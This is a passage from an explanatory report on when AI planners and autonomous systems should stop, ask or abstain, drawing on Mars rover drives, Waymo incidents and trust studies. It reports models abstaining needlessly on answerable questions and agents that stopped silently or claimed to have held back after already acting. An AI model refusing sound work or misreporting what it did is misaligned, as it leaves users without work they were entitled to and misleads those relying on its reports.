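Reporting the extra number may leave the agent less reasoning for the task. In runs that failed only with the two-number method, Matsnev found long discussions of whether the request was clear and little thought about the next action. Averaged over all models and tasks, success fell only from 28.6% to 27.0%, which could be chance, but DeepSeek's success on the modified chores fell from 54% to 23%. Training may avoid this trade-off. Matsnev cites SAGE-Agent, a small model whose accuracy at seeking clarification rose from 36.5% to 65.2% after training with a reward that accounted for its certainty.

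### The cost of stopping too often

Some recent models abstain often, whether or not the right answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain, then replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When the right answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63%. Not all of these abstentions are mistakes, since it is reasonable for a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. But removing the right answer raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, with Astra's rising to about 74%. If half the questions had no right answer, the answer would be missing in only about 54% of the cases where Astra abstained.

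Needless refusals matter more in ordinary use than in these tests because most real requests are sound. Suppose a company gives its planning tool 100 requests, of which five are impossible. If the tool stops on four of those five and on 10% of the sound requests, it stops 13.5 times on average, and about 70% of those stops are needless. At $200 of an engineer's time per stop, the total cost is $2,700. If each bad plan would have cost $5,000, catching four saves $20,000, and the stops are worth their cost. If a bad plan would have cost only $400, the stops save $1,600 and the company loses money. The same tool could therefore be worth using for database moves but too cautious for routine updates.

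The harm also depends on how the tool stops. In 18% of the runs where Liu and colleagues wanted the agent to abstain, it took no harmful action but neither said it was declining nor asked a question, so the user might assume the work was done. In another 2.6%, the agent claimed to have held back after it had already acted or delivered the work. For the database move, the tool should check the disk space before it copies anything and tell the manager how much is missing.

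## The Mars rover drives planned by AI: checking the plan outside the model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres across Mars on routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first AI-planned drives on another world. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody can steer it live from Earth. Human drivers normally study images of the terrain, lay out a trail of waypoints (fixed points where the rover starts new instructions), send the plan to Mars and see the results later.

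For the two drives, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data and picked out features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path and criticised and revised its own waypoints. Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for an earlier Mars mission.

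Neither account mentions a confidence score. The engineers relied on three checks outside the model: a simulation, a review by the rover's drivers, and the rover's own obstacle avoidance. Claude's self-criticism could not replace these checks because it added no new information about the terrain, and a coding agent that reviews its own patch has the same limitation.

### The simulation and the sand ripples

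The engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's software. The simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route.

This tests the commands well but the route less well, because the simulated ground is only as accurate as the data behind it. If the simulation treats loose sand as firm ground, all 500,000 variables can look normal. The simulation also can't predict the exact path, because the rover does some of its own steering. In a mission update about drives that last several days, JPL's Vandi Verma explains that planners can't know exactly where an autonomous drive will end, so the next day's plan has to allow for that.

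The drivers then reviewed the routes and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. One was at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Sand can be a serious hazard to rovers, and Spirit never moved again after driving into a sand trap in 2009.

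A confidence score would probably not have revealed this problem. If the corridor looked simple from orbit, ten sampled routes might all have gone through it in much the same way, and their agreement would have suggested high confidence. Calibration would have helped only a little, because a calibrated tool can still give every segment the same score, like the one that printed 60% beside every plan. At best, the tool might have marked that segment as doubtful because the orbital image was too coarse to show the edges of the ripples. The drivers would then have known where to look, but would still have needed the ground images to correct the route.

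The images already existed, so the simplest fix would have been to give them to Claude. A planning tool could also list the data it used for each segment, so a reviewer can see what is missing. But ground images don't cover a whole route. According to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, the drivers set the first stretch of the 10 December drive themselves, using the rover's pictures of the surface ahead.

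### Getting a probability from a simulator

A simulator can also estimate the probability of success. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a simulated Moon rover that must drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach its goal within 24 hours. Drilling takes 16.5 of those hours, and the rover's speed is uncertain. A conventional search program plans the route. A language model can then have the simulator run the plan many times with random speeds and report how often the rover succeeds and how long it takes.

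The probability therefore comes from the simulator, and the language model only reports it. The model's answers were faithful to the planner's output 90.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the same model without tools. Because about one answer in eleven was unfaithful, the display should take the probability directly from the simulator. Even then, the probability covers only the kinds of uncertainty that the simulation includes.

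### Worst-case bounds on the rover

Perseverance's navigation software, ENav, makes the last check on Mars. It looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. ENav builds a height map from pairs of images and chooses a path towards the next waypoint, staying inside "keep-in zones". JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover considering several paths, so ENav was running on at least that drive.

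*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes how ENav chooses from a list of candidate paths. It ranks them, mainly by how soon each should get the rover to its goal, and then tests the highest-ranked ones for safety with an algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). An exact test would have to work out how six wheels and a jointed suspension settle on uneven ground, which takes too long on the rover's slow processor. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, designed ACE to calculate the worst case instead:

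1. For each position along a path, draw a box around the ground that each wheel might touch.
2. Find the lowest and highest ground in each box.
3. Calculate the most extreme tilt, suspension angles and body height that those wheel heights could produce.
4. Reject the position if any worst case breaks a safety limit.

The limits apply to the tilt, the clearance under the body, the suspension angles and the height range within each box.

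Take a simplified rover with one wheel on each side, 2 metres apart, and a body 1 metre wide whose underside is 60 cm above flat ground. The left wheel's box contains a rock, so the ground there is between 0 and 20 cm high. In the right wheel's box it is between −10 and 0 cm. The tilt is steepest with the left wheel on top of the rock and the right wheel at its lowest:

worst tilt = arcsin((0.20 + 0.10) / 2) ≈ 8.6°.

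The middle of the underside is lowest, at 55 cm, when both wheels are as low as they can be. A tilt of 8.6° lowers one edge of the body by another 7.5 cm. If the highest ground under the body is a 35 cm rock, then, leaving out some small terms,

worst clearance = 55 − 7.5 − 35 = 12.5 cm.

With a maximum tilt of 16° and a minimum clearance of 15 cm, this position passes on tilt but fails on clearance, so ENav gives the path an infinite cost. The path is actually safe, because the smallest clearance that could occur is 17.5 cm. The body can't be at its lowest and its steepest at the same time, since the steepest tilt requires the left wheel to be up on the rock.

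Otsu and colleagues accept such errors because rejecting a safe path only wastes time, while one collision could end the mission. Under the rule for the database move, a failure this serious would put the threshold close to 100%. ACE can apply a standard this strict without a probability, but its measurements of the ground must be correct.

In simulations with perfect height maps, the rover's true state was always within the bounds. On a test rover that measured the ground with cameras, it was within them for 98.74% of samples over 130 metres of driving. The worst violations were about 3° of tilt and 12 mm of clearance. After a 15 mm margin was added to the measured heights, all samples were within the bounds. In the example, that margin would reduce the worst clearance to about 10 cm, making the check more cautious still. A worst-case bound is in effect a range with 100% claimed coverage,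 and engineers have to check that claim with real sensors, as they would for any other range.

The team also compared ACE with the method used on earlier rovers, which treats every obstacle as if it were wider by the rover's radius. They simulated 20 terrains for each level of rock cover, and in each run the rover had to reach a point 20 metres away.

| Ground covered by rocks | Older method | ACE | Exact calculation |
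|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% reached the goal, with 33% extra distance | At least 95%, with almost no extra distance | All, with almost no extra distance |
| 15% | None | At least 95%, with 12% extra distance | All, with almost no extra distance |
| 20% | None | Far fewer than at 15%, with 33% extra distance | All, with 3% extra distance |

The older method was safe but useless in dense rock, partly because it never let the rover drive over rocks that would fit beneath it. ACE's tighter bounds made much more of the ground usable. Most of the landing area has less than 15% rock cover, so ACE's failures at 20% matter less than they might seem.

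### When no path passes

If every path fails, the rover stops until the software finds a solution. *MLNav* (2022) points out that when the only safe path is at the bottom of the ranking, ENav has to test all the others first. When several paths are safe, it may choose a worse one because the best is ranked too low to be tested. *MLNav* and the 2020 paper on path planning therefore use machine learning to improve the search, while ACE still tests the paths. A poor prediction can waste time or lead to a longer route, but it can't make an unsafe path pass the check. Claude's waypoints had a similar role, since the rover's software could still reject paths between them.

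The drivers decide how much of this protection is active. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance has covered about 75% of its distance in a mode that steers around obstacles. Another mode only stops the rover at obstacles. For about 23% of the distance, the rover followed the path sent from Earth, whatever its cameras showed. A plan sent in that mode depends entirely on the checks made on Earth.

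Stopping is a good default on Mars because a parked rover is usually safe, unlike a car that stops in traffic. But a rover that stops can lose a lot of driving time. ENav originally rejected any tilt above 16°, a limit based on how a test rover performed in pure sand dunes. That limit allowed nearly all the driving on the crater floor, but for two months in 2024 steeper slopes and denser rocks ruled out autonomous driving. The team later used simulations to justify changes to such limits.

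A cautious default can be wrong for a particular place. Perseverance measures its actual movement using visual odometry, which tracks features in successive images. The method has worked 99.83% of the time, but one 75-metre stretch of ground was so featureless that it produced 42% of the mission's visual odometry failures and stopped drives on two days. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. This exception was reasonable because the ground was firm and the rover was designed to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

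The rover has since begun to repeat calculations of its position as a check. In February 2026, it found its position by matching its own images to an orbital map. The processor for this task has faulty memory, so the rover accepts a position only when two results agree, normally to within 10 cm. Agreement is better evidence here than among a language model's answers, because random memory faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong position twice. However, agreement would not reveal an error in the map.

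### Sand that looks firm

ACE checks the shape of the ground, which doesn't show how well the wheels will grip. Low, smooth sand ripples could meet every limit on tilt and clearance and still trap a wheel. The drivers' review was therefore probably the most important of the three checks for the corridor in Claude's route. If the rover had driven into the ripples, visual odometry could have detected slipping, but only after the wheels had started to slip.

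Human review has the same weakness when the images are misleading. In 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail, which was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The soil was much looser than it looked, and many drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The planners got the rover up by steering towards an area where rocks showed through the soil, sometimes driving backwards or across the slope. More simulations based on the same wrong assumption about the soil would have given the same wrong answer, but the rover's slip limits worked because they relied on measurements of how the wheels were actually moving.

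### How much two drives can show

Both drives went well, but a planner whose routes failed half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of succeeding twice in a row. The two drives make up about 1% of the distance Perseverance had covered by then. They also tested Claude's plan together with the drivers' corrections and the rover's own steering, so they don't show how Claude's original routes would have done without them.

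The demonstration was carefully prepared, and the main accounts come from the two organisations that ran it. The accounts differ on some points that affect how much credit Claude deserves. JPL's announcement describes a route made "without the input of human route planners", using the same images and data that human planners use. But Anthropic reports that the drivers changed the route using images Claude hadn't seen, and NASA credits the drivers with the start of the second drive. Anthropic also reports the engineers' estimate that Claude would halve route-planning time, without saying whether this includes the time spent checking the route.

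A better test would have Claude and human drivers plan the same past drives from the same images, then count the corrections each plan needed. JPL does not appear to have published such a comparison or any technical paper on the demonstration. Maimone and colleagues cover the mission up to 21 December 2025 without mentioning the AI-planned drives, and Ho and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite only the press release. There is also no sign that AI planning has become routine. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026), published in October, still describes the rover as driving itself between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

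## Driverless cars: when asking or stopping becomes the hazard

Driverless taxis use much the same default as a Mars rover, but unlike a parked rover, a car that stops in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it, including ambulances. When a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote assistance team. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the operator gives advice but does not take control, and the car may stand still until the advice arrives. This works as long as only a few cars need advice at the same time.

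### The blackout of 20 December 2025

That Saturday, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the cars also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation spiked, staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

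Waymo at first refused to tell the state regulator how many stops there had been, calling the number a trade secret, but then disclosed it in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. According to Waymo (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, or about two per car. Some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as heavy traffic. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, the cars would have made more than three quarters of the crossings without a two-minute wait.

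The cars had little trouble in the first hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55. The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing on the blackout, reports that Waymo waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

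After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases someone had to fetch the car, according to the hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

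Waymo's hotline for emergency crews also failed. City staff called it 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, when the legal limit is 30 seconds. The blackout had therefore overloaded both the staff who could answer the cars and the staff who could help the city move them. More than two years earlier, San Francisco officials had warned the state that growing interference from driverless cars would undermine stretched emergency services (City & County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023).

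Nobody outside Waymo knows how long the cars waited for answers. The Commission asked how long the stops had lasted, but Waymo's reply gave no durations. The company also declined to tell the city how many remote operators it has per car.

### Why the staff fell behind

An illustrative calculation shows how a team that copes easily on ordinary days can fail in a blackout. The fleet of 2,500 cars and the team of 70 assistants are close to figures in news reports, but the other numbers are invented.

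Suppose all the cars and assistants are at work, each answer takes one minute, and each car needs help about once every 50 minutes. The team gets an average of 50 requests a minute and can answer 70. The cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one street and a burst pipe in another, so the number of requests stays fairly close to that average. It exceeds 70 in about three minutes out of every thousand, and the team soon clears the excess.

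Now suppose a blackout covers an area with 800 of the cars. They keep reaching dark signals, so each one asks again ten minutes after its last answer. The other 1,700 cars carry on as before. Requests jump to 80 + 34 = 114 a minute, and the queue starts growing by 44 cars a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car can't reach another signal. If W is the number of minutes from a request to its answer, the queue settles when

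800 / (10 + W) + 1,700 / (50 + W) = 70,

which gives a W of about 9.3 minutes. Nearly half of the 800 cars are then standing still at any moment, although each needs only one minute of an assistant's time.

The team could handle 40% more requests than it usually got. That margin is generous when requests are independent, but too small when one event causes many of them. The same was true of delays in the ten-task project. Hiring more assistants, for a total of 105, would let the team just about keep up with this blackout, but if the blackout affected 1,600 of the cars, the wait would be back to about eight minutes.

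The queue also affects when a car should ask, because a question to remote assistance costs more as the queue gets longer, whereas a review of the database plan had a fixed price. If crossing wrongly costs $10,000 on average and a one-minute wait costs $1, then by the same cost rule a car should ask whenever it is less than 99.99% sure. If the wait is nine minutes and blocks a junction, at a cost of $50, the threshold drops to 99.5%, and a car that is 99.8% sure should go. The threshold might not drop that far in practice, because other drivers are less predictable in a blackout and a wrong decision could cost more. Waymo says it established its confirmation rules "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment and is now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

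### One answer for the whole fleet

Cars at dark signals were sending much the same request, but each needed a separate answer. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which notifies every car there of the power cut and reduces the number of requests. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city that cars at dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the illustration, if the 800 cars went back to one request every 50 minutes, the queue would disappear without extra staff. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, because a hundred in a few minutes suggest a power cut, which would be hard to infer from a single request.

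Regional marking adds a risk, because if staff mark the wrong area or leave the mark in place too long, every car there may drive with too little caution at the same time. Junctions in a blackout can also be harder to handle than a four-way stop, because police may be directing traffic by hand, as they were that evening. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already fixed this in software, and there is no sign that fewer confirmations caused it, but a human check might catch this kind of mistake.

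Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault. The timeline fits this view, since the cars were behaving as Waymo had designed them to, and the company kept them in service for almost an hour after requests had surged. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argue that once a company's fleet passes a certain size, it should need additional permits that require it to show it can handle a large-scale failure. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address.

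More staff would not solve every problem. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. If three are in line at a junction, answering the third does not help until the first has moved, so a team that answers requests in order of arrival wastes some of its time. Smith also notes that if the power cut had taken down wireless communications, the cars could not have received any help. They therefore need a fallback that works without a person, as the cluster manager does with its autoscaler.

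For a car, that would usually mean getting out of the traffic lane before it waits. Smith thinks the industry's classification should reflect this. A "level 4" car is supposed to reach a safe stop by itself, so Smith suggests that one that just pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, belongs at level 3, which relies on a person to take over.

### The danger of getting out of the way

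Moving aside can be more dangerous than blocking the road. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled over, which was its cautious default after a collision, and dragged her underneath it. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, as Insurance Journal recounts.

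Pulling over after a minor bump is sensible because it clears the lane, but it is safe only if the car has confirmed that nobody is underneath or beside it. A default that involves movement therefore needs its own check. A car that can't identify what it has hit should stay where it is, because moving could kill someone, while a blocked lane usually delays other drivers by a few minutes.

Waymo had a less serious failure of this kind with school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended while children get on or off. Waymo had also programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes how these two aims conflicted after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other drivers'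 intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out.

The earlier software had the same rule about priority vehicles, but the fault appeared only when a different part of the program changed, so a test of the rule alone might have missed it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. In November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritise clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus.

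### When the remote assistant is wrong

Cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. In one case the car stopped and asked for help, and the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026:

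1. A school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop signs extended.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.
3. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. An assistant in Michigan replied "No".
5. The car drove past the bus while the stop signs were still out.

Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No".

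The car's default was right, since it stopped and asked. The failure came afterwards, when one wrong answer was enough to set it moving again. A planning tool should weigh a person's answer against its own evidence. Suppose a car estimates a 90% chance that a bus is loading, and assistants answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still

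(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

These numbers are invented, because neither the car's estimate nor the assistants' error rate is public. But they show why even a reliable assistant's answer may not be enough when the car has strong evidence against it. A "No" from a second assistant would lower the chance to about 2%, if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. The delay in waiting for that second answer would usually be minor compared with the risk of hitting a child.

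A second opinion on every question would double the work of the remote team, which was already strained during the blackout. Waymo could reserve second opinions for cases where the first answer contradicts the car's own estimate and a mistake could kill someone, which would exclude a dark signal on an empty street.

Waymo could also have withdrawn its cars altogether. Austin's school district reported at least 19 violations, according to School Bus Fleet, and asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running. Waymo refused, Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what rule a company should use to decide when to stop operating after its cars have repeatedly broken traffic law. A confidence score for each decision can't settle this, because the score may be high each time a car makes the same mistake.

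### Driving into closed lanes

On freeways, Waymo's cars kept going where they should have stopped. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic.

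Similar incidents had been happening since spring, and Waymo had changed its software more than once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp, and seven in the Bay Area on one day in May, in which cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. There were eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company released another update on 6 November to reduce the problem. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

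It matters a great deal whether the cars registered any uncertainty before they entered, but neither the spring recall report nor the published accounts of the November recall say whether they did, or whether any car contacted remote assistance. According to the spring report, the software in the May incidents may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

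These causes call for different remedies. If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it may register no uncertainty, so stricter thresholds for asking would not help. It needs better recognition or an external list of closures. If it recognises the cones but treats another hazard as more urgent, its priorities need correcting. The summer update tried to address both problems. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, and Waymo expanded what remote assistants could do once a car was inside one. Neither of these last two measures helps a car that hasn't detected anything unusual.

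A flood in April 2026 is a clearer case, because the car did detect the danger. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed but still drove into the flooded section. The report describes this as a general defect on faster roads, where the cars might slow but not stop for such water. Slowing down is a sensible default for an unclear object far ahead, but the wrong one for deep water if the car then drives in anyway.

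As an interim remedy for floods, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It has done much the same with freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including those outside California. It still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

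This is abstention for a whole class of cases, and it doesn't depend on a car noticing that anything is wrong. It makes sense when the cars' own warnings have proved unreliable or their reliability is unknown. However, passengers get slower trips even when the freeway has no construction.

Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes as of 30 November 2026. The DMV has set no date for lifting its restriction and will do so only when the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo points out that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. This is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because even if one entry in twenty led to a collision, there would be a 57% chance of 11 entries without one.

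### The crash record

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Potter reports that the company puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers and its rate of injury crashes 82% below. Waymo also told the San Francisco hearing that crashes causing serious injury or death were 88% less frequent in the city. These are the company's own comparisons, but the differences are large, so a city that replaced Waymo's cars with human drivers because of the blackout might well have more injuries.

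However, crash rates don't measure most of the harm in these incidents. Waymo's crash rate doesn't rise when a stalled car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes, or when a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone. An average over millions of miles also changes little when hundreds of cars fail together on a single evening. Regulators could ask for two more figures: how many minutes the cars spend blocking traffic per million miles, and how long they wait for remote assistance in the worst hour of the year. The second figure would show whether a company has enough staff for a blackout, which its average response time could easily hide.

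## What people do with a plan and the confidence shown beside it

A warning from a planning tool is useful only if it changes what the reader does. The remote assistant in Austin had to answer one yes-or-no question, but a manager who receives a ten-page plan for a database move has to decide which parts to trust, and the doubtful parts read as smoothly as the rest. Most experiments on how people decide what to trust have used quiz or medical questions, not engineering plans, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

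### Longer explanations inspire more confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence with the confidence readers inferred from its words. Each of 301 people read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities and did not show it to the readers. The models, all old now, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice exam questions and GPT-4o for trivia.

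With ordinary explanations, the readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. Readers were also overconfident on the exam questions. This may be partly because the team picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

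In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their length varied. GPT-3.5's shortest were bare statements of about nine words, and its long ones typically ran to 115. Readers were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. A planning tool that adds a paragraph of justification to a doubtful step may therefore make the step look safer without helping the reader judge it.

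Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a tool whose wording matches the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match. The readers' calibration and discrimination improved, but their answers to the exam questions did not. Most of them didn't know the subjects. They went along with the model in 82% of their answers. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader can get a better one, so a flag on the copying speed in the database plan should come with the command for a trial copy or the name of someone who has measured the speed.

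### When an answer is available, few people say "I don't know"

In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. The figures come from five experiments with 3,132 people, which Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. To make the advice wrong, the researchers wrote six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and used a model that nearly always answered them incorrectly.

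The fall in accuracy therefore isn't evidence that AI advice usually makes people less accurate. The headline figures also come from separate analyses. The drop from 44% to 3% comes from one experiment with 310 people, while the accuracy figures combine all the conditions that had no money at stake.

Most importantly, people stopped declining to answer, although they could decline at any time. In the third experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under that rule, answering pays on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

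| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the payment rule, the average loss over six questions works out to 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. People were a little more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were right, but they still declined far less often than people who had no AI.

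In the second experiment, people with AI were more confident but less accurate. They rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average and got 10% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points. People with neither AI nor money at stake rated theirs at 30 and got 28% right, which is close to calibrated.

Having to request the advice made little difference. When it appeared automatically, the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%. Hiding a doubtful figure behind a "show estimate" button would therefore probably help little. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test advice that came with a confidence score, and they note that people may behave differently when the advice is usually right. Even so, a planning tool that fills every field with a plausible number removes the blank that might have led someone to phone the supplier. If the tool has no data on an item, it should leave the field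 empty and say what is missing.

### Finding the fault in a tidy plan

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether a plan with numbered steps is easier to check than a block of reasoning, using 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 solved short problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning and plan-and-solve, which sets out a plan and then carries it out. The researchers planted a single error in some solutions and asked participants whether there was an error and, if so, in which step.

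| | Plain reasoning | Plan, then solution | Ordered sub-questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that something was wrong | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 24 of 26 |
| Raised a false alarm on a correct solution | 2 of 26 | 5 of 26 | 5 of 24 |
| Picked the right step, if they named one | 21 of 22 | 12 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Chose the format as most helpful overall | 11 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

People noticed more than 90% of the errors in all six formats, so the tidy plan did not cause them to miss errors. The paper's warning is about false alarms on correct solutions, but the evidence for it is weak, because a gap between two and five out of 26 arises by chance about four times in ten. The evidence that people had trouble locating errors is stronger. With the tidy plan, people who named a faulty step picked the wrong one nearly half the time, and none of the 12 who found the right step correctly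 described what was wrong with it. But that format had only six faulty texts, so one or two obscure errors could account for much of this result.

Participants also knew they were looking for errors, and about half of the solutions had one. A manager reading the fortieth routine plan of the month has less reason to expect an error. In another part of the study, people rated themselves least likely to verify the tidy plan before relying on it. It was also most often chosen as the most helpful format for evaluating AI output. A company that picks its plan format by asking users which they like best may end up with one in which users more often blame the wrong step.

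### Percentages and hedges

In *When Should I Trust This?*, the largest recent comparison of displays, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one mock chatbot conversation about gardening, maths or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no indicator, a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Confidence and source indicators both slightly affected how people rated the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the display.

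If planning tools work the same way, users who can see how earlier plans turned out will probably judge the tool by that record and pay less attention to its labels. However, the experiment measured people's opinions after a single answer, not what they did next.

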